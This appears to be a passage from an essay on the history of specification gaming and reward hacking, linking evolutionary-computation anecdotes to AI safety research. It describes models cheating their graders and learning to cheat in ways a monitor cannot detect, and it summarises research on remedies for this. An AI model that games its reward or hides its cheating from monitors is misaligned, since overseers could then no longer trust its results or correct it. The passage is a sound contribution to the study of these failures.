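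Lehman's 2019 chapter is the best evidence about evolutionary computation. He had worked in the field on novelty search since 2008 and had helped collect the anecdotes. He took all five of his safety categories from Amodei and colleagues and discussed each in turn. He suggested that his field might have underestimated and understudied reward hacking because so few cases were published.

The borrowed categories also helped him notice problems that the anecdotes had not revealed. In discussing negative side effects, he observed that simulated worlds for evolved robots usually contain only walls and whatever the task requires, so the experiments could not show whether a robot would break other objects, such as a vase. He proposed adding fragile objects and deep holes to standard tests. He also recommended more human judgement during evolution, similar to breeding by hand, but acknowledged that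 people quickly tire of providing it.

Lehman thought evolutionary researchers could help AI safety in return, by using methods that search for variety to produce unusual situations in which to test other AI systems. This develops the idea behind Feldt's workbench. Given Tierra and Avida, it was also fair of him to ask whether safety research designed for systems with an explicit objective would apply to open-ended evolution, which has none.

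It is uncertain what would have happened without AI safety research. The idea of writing the anecdotes down arose about a decade before 2018, so evolutionary researchers would probably have published a collection anyway. They had shown much less sign of defining the general failure or running experiments on it. I expect software engineers would still have studied overfitted patches, and machine learning researchers would have met the problem as soon as they trained capable agents on simple rewards. A single research topic covering patches, robots and language models seems less likely to have appeared by 2016.

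### Old bugs under a new name?

A sceptical evolutionary researcher could say that safety writers gave well-known bugs an alarming name and presented them as a discovery, and much of the record up to 2018 fits that description. Bostrom's account of strange solutions adds no mechanism beyond those Bird and Layzell had described, and researchers routinely fixed scores after watching them fail long before anyone called such failures a safety problem.

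A shared name had some practical value. Software engineers used the word "overfitting", which covers a patch that fails on new tests but not a candidate program that deletes the answer file. "Specification gaming" covers both, so a researcher who has seen one has a reason to check for the other. The term's breadth is also a drawback, because it groups a harmless bug in an old game with a model that breaks a promise to satisfy its grader.

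The objection is much weaker against the later research. Pan and colleagues varied the strength of the optimiser and measured the damage. Other researchers have worked on remedies that do not depend on finding each loophole. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. Ofria had seen much the same result from selection when he deleted every organism that his test caught.

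Their method directs what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters and removes that set after training, rather than penalising the cheating. In their experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed. They tested only small models and simple monitors, so the method may not work on larger models. Ofria solved his own problem by measuring replication directly in the population, but researchers cannot always directly measure what a model is supposed to achieve.
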